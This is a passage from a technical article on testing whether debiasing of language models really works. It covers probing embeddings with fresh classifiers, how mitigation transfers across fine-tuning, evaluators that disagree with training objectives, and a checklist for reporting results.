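One test is to freeze the trained model, compute its embeddings and train a new classifier to predict gender or race from them. This can reveal demographic information that the classifier used in training no longer detects. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder for tweets until its adversary network identified race 49.0% of the time, no better than guessing. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data, reached 56.0%, and on 166,000 new tweets it reached 59.7%. Likewise, after FGM training against an attribute classifier, a new classifier may still succeed where the original fails.

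Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found much more left over in word embeddings. They examined two debiasing methods that had scored well on a common measure of bias, the component of a word's embedding along the direction from "she" to "he". Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender association, leaving out explicitly gendered words such as "mother". They trained a classifier on 1,000 of these words and tested it on the rest. They also sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without using any labels:

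| | Classifier accuracy, before → after debiasing (%) | Match between clusters and gender, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender direction removed afterwards | 98.3 → 88.9 | 99.9 → 92.5 |
| Embeddings trained to isolate gender | 98.7 → 96.5 | 100 → 85.6 |

The association remains because debiasing hardly changes which words are close together. "Nurse" is no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". The measure had looked good because the methods were designed to reduce exactly the difference it measures.

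One reply to such results is that the fresh classifier may itself be overfitting. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiments in which the main task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user. The fresh classifier generalised poorly to new samples and new domains, so it had relied on quirks of the original data. It should therefore be tested on texts from a different sample.

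The more important reply is that a model may encode race without using it. Shen and colleagues compared eight training methods, and three of them show how far the two can come apart. The gated model receives the protected attribute as an extra input and trains on balanced data, while the contrastive model mixes the embeddings of different groups together:

| | Tweets: TPR gap (points) | Tweets: race recovered (%) | Biographies: TPR gap (points) | Biographies: gender recovered (%) |
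|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 38.8 | 87.9 | 14.9 | 98.0 |
| Contrastive | 11.9 | 54.2 | 15.7 | 76.3 |
| Gated | 9.9 | 100 | 9.6 | 100 |

The model from which the attribute is perfectly recoverable has the smallest gaps of the three. Across all eight methods, the correlation between hiding the attribute and fairness was 0.07 on the tweets and −0.22 on the biographies. These correlations are rough because there are so few methods and one of them was built to reveal the attribute. But the individual cases show that measuring recoverability cannot replace a fairness test. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about the associations between groups and loaded words.

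Training the fresh classifier on the model's output scores instead of its embeddings tests whether the model uses the attribute. If the classifier can recover race from the scores on a test set where race and sentiment are unrelated, then race, or something correlated with it, influenced the predictions. Han and colleagues' best ensemble of adversaries hardly changed how well race could be recovered from the embeddings, but recovery from the output scores fell from 70.1% to 61.1%, which is consistent with the smaller TPR gap.

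Demographic information left in the embeddings still matters if others will reuse them, because a model trained for a new task could rely on it.

### Retest after further fine-tuning and on another task

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation of the data can guarantee equalized odds for arbitrary tasks. A model that passes a bias test on occupation classification therefore needs a new test before anyone uses it to detect toxic comments.

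Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of a gain survives. They debiased RoBERTa while training it on one dataset, replaced its last layer, then fine-tuned the whole model on other data with no further debiasing. They used adversary networks and a penalty on the influence of identity terms, not FGM or PGD. The scores below add up how far the false positive rate for each identity term differs from the overall rate, on 77,000 template sentences. Lower is better:

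| Final training data | No earlier training | Earlier training, no debiasing | Earlier training with debiasing | Debiasing on the final data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts, after other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Gab posts, after Stormfront posts | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront posts, after Gab posts | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Gab is a social network and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum. The scores in the third column are well below those in the first, so the gain seems to carry over. But the second column shows that earlier training without debiasing produced about a third of the drop in the first row and 70% to 77% of it in the other two. Debiasing on the final data worked much better in all three cases.

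Without that control, another of their results would have misled in the opposite direction, by suggesting that debiasing had made the bias worse. They debiased a model on biographies and then trained it to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Its gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 9.3 points, wider than the 8.0 of a model with no earlier training. A model with earlier training but no debiasing had a gap of 10.5, so the earlier training had widened the gap and debiasing had narrowed it slightly.

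Freezing the encoder to protect a gain usually made the results worse. On the Stormfront posts, it raised the bias score from 6.9 to 8.2 and lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from 56.4 to 47.3. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder has less expressive power and so relies on simple shortcuts. Combining several kinds of debiasing was also unreliable. One version that targeted three biases at once failed to learn the pronoun task in five of six runs.

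Newer evidence is mixed too. *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (Masoudian, Frohman and colleagues, 2024) trained adapters for new tasks on a version of BERT already debiased for gender. On biographies, a newly trained classifier recovered gender slightly less often than from ordinary BERT (64.5% against 67.0%), but on detecting mentions in tweets it did so more often (73.7% against 70.7%). These figures don't measure whether the model's decisions became fairer. Arzaghi and colleagues did measure decisions, and found that 23 of 27 fairness scores improved after fine-tuning, although most improvements were small.

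### Use a measure that training did not optimise

A method's objective and an outside evaluator can show changes in opposite directions. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) examined climate change messages that language models had written for different audiences, with 660 pairs for men and women and 1,980 for different age groups. The methods in the study rewrote finished messages without using gradients, but the problem applies to any method that optimises a score.

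One method edited words to shrink the difference between the two messages in each pair on a "persuasion bias index", which scores agency, certainty and imperative language. For the gender pairs, the average difference fell from 0.727 to 0.309. Two language models not used in the editing, Gemma and Olmo, then rated on a scale from 0 to 3 how differently the messages in each pair were framed. Each rating averaged scores for warmth and three qualities closely related to the index. In both sets of ratings, the disparity grew, by 0.053 and 0.063. The same reversal occurred for age and for two other methods that targeted the index.

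The evaluators gave identical ratings in only 25% to 69% of cases, depending on the question, and Olmo's averages were up to 0.78 higher. They agreed much more on whether a change had helped. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to use the same evaluator and prompt throughout. It is also unclear whether readers would notice these differences, because one human annotator's ratings had a correlation of only 0.21 to 0.35 with the models' ratings.

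In Islam's experiments, a policy that let a judge model choose which message in a pair to edit beat a policy with a fixed rule. A control that edited the same pairs without the judge's choice of direction reproduced 57% to 64% of this advantage on the four-quality average, so most of the benefit came from editing more pairs.

In FGM and PGD training, neither a lower loss under the training attack nor a weaker attribute classifier is evidence of fairness.

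### What to report

The way a study combines its gaps can decide which model wins. If one model has gaps of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20 in three occupations and another has 0.10 in each, the first has the lower average (0.08 against 0.10) and the second the lower root mean square (0.10 against 0.12). The choice therefore has to come before the results. The first two items below follow the checklist in *Fair Enough*. A report of a debiasing result should contain:

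- the number of test texts for every combination of class and group
- the fairness measure, how it combines groups and classes, and the reason for that choice
- accuracy and each group's true positive rate at every perturbation size, with the rule for choosing the final one
- the same figures for random noise and for ordinary fine-tuning of the same network
- the number of seeds, the spread between them and an interval for the change in the gap
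- separate results for names, groups and intersections that training did not use
- how well a fresh classifier recovers the attribute from the embeddings and from the outputs
- results after further fine-tuning and on at least one other task
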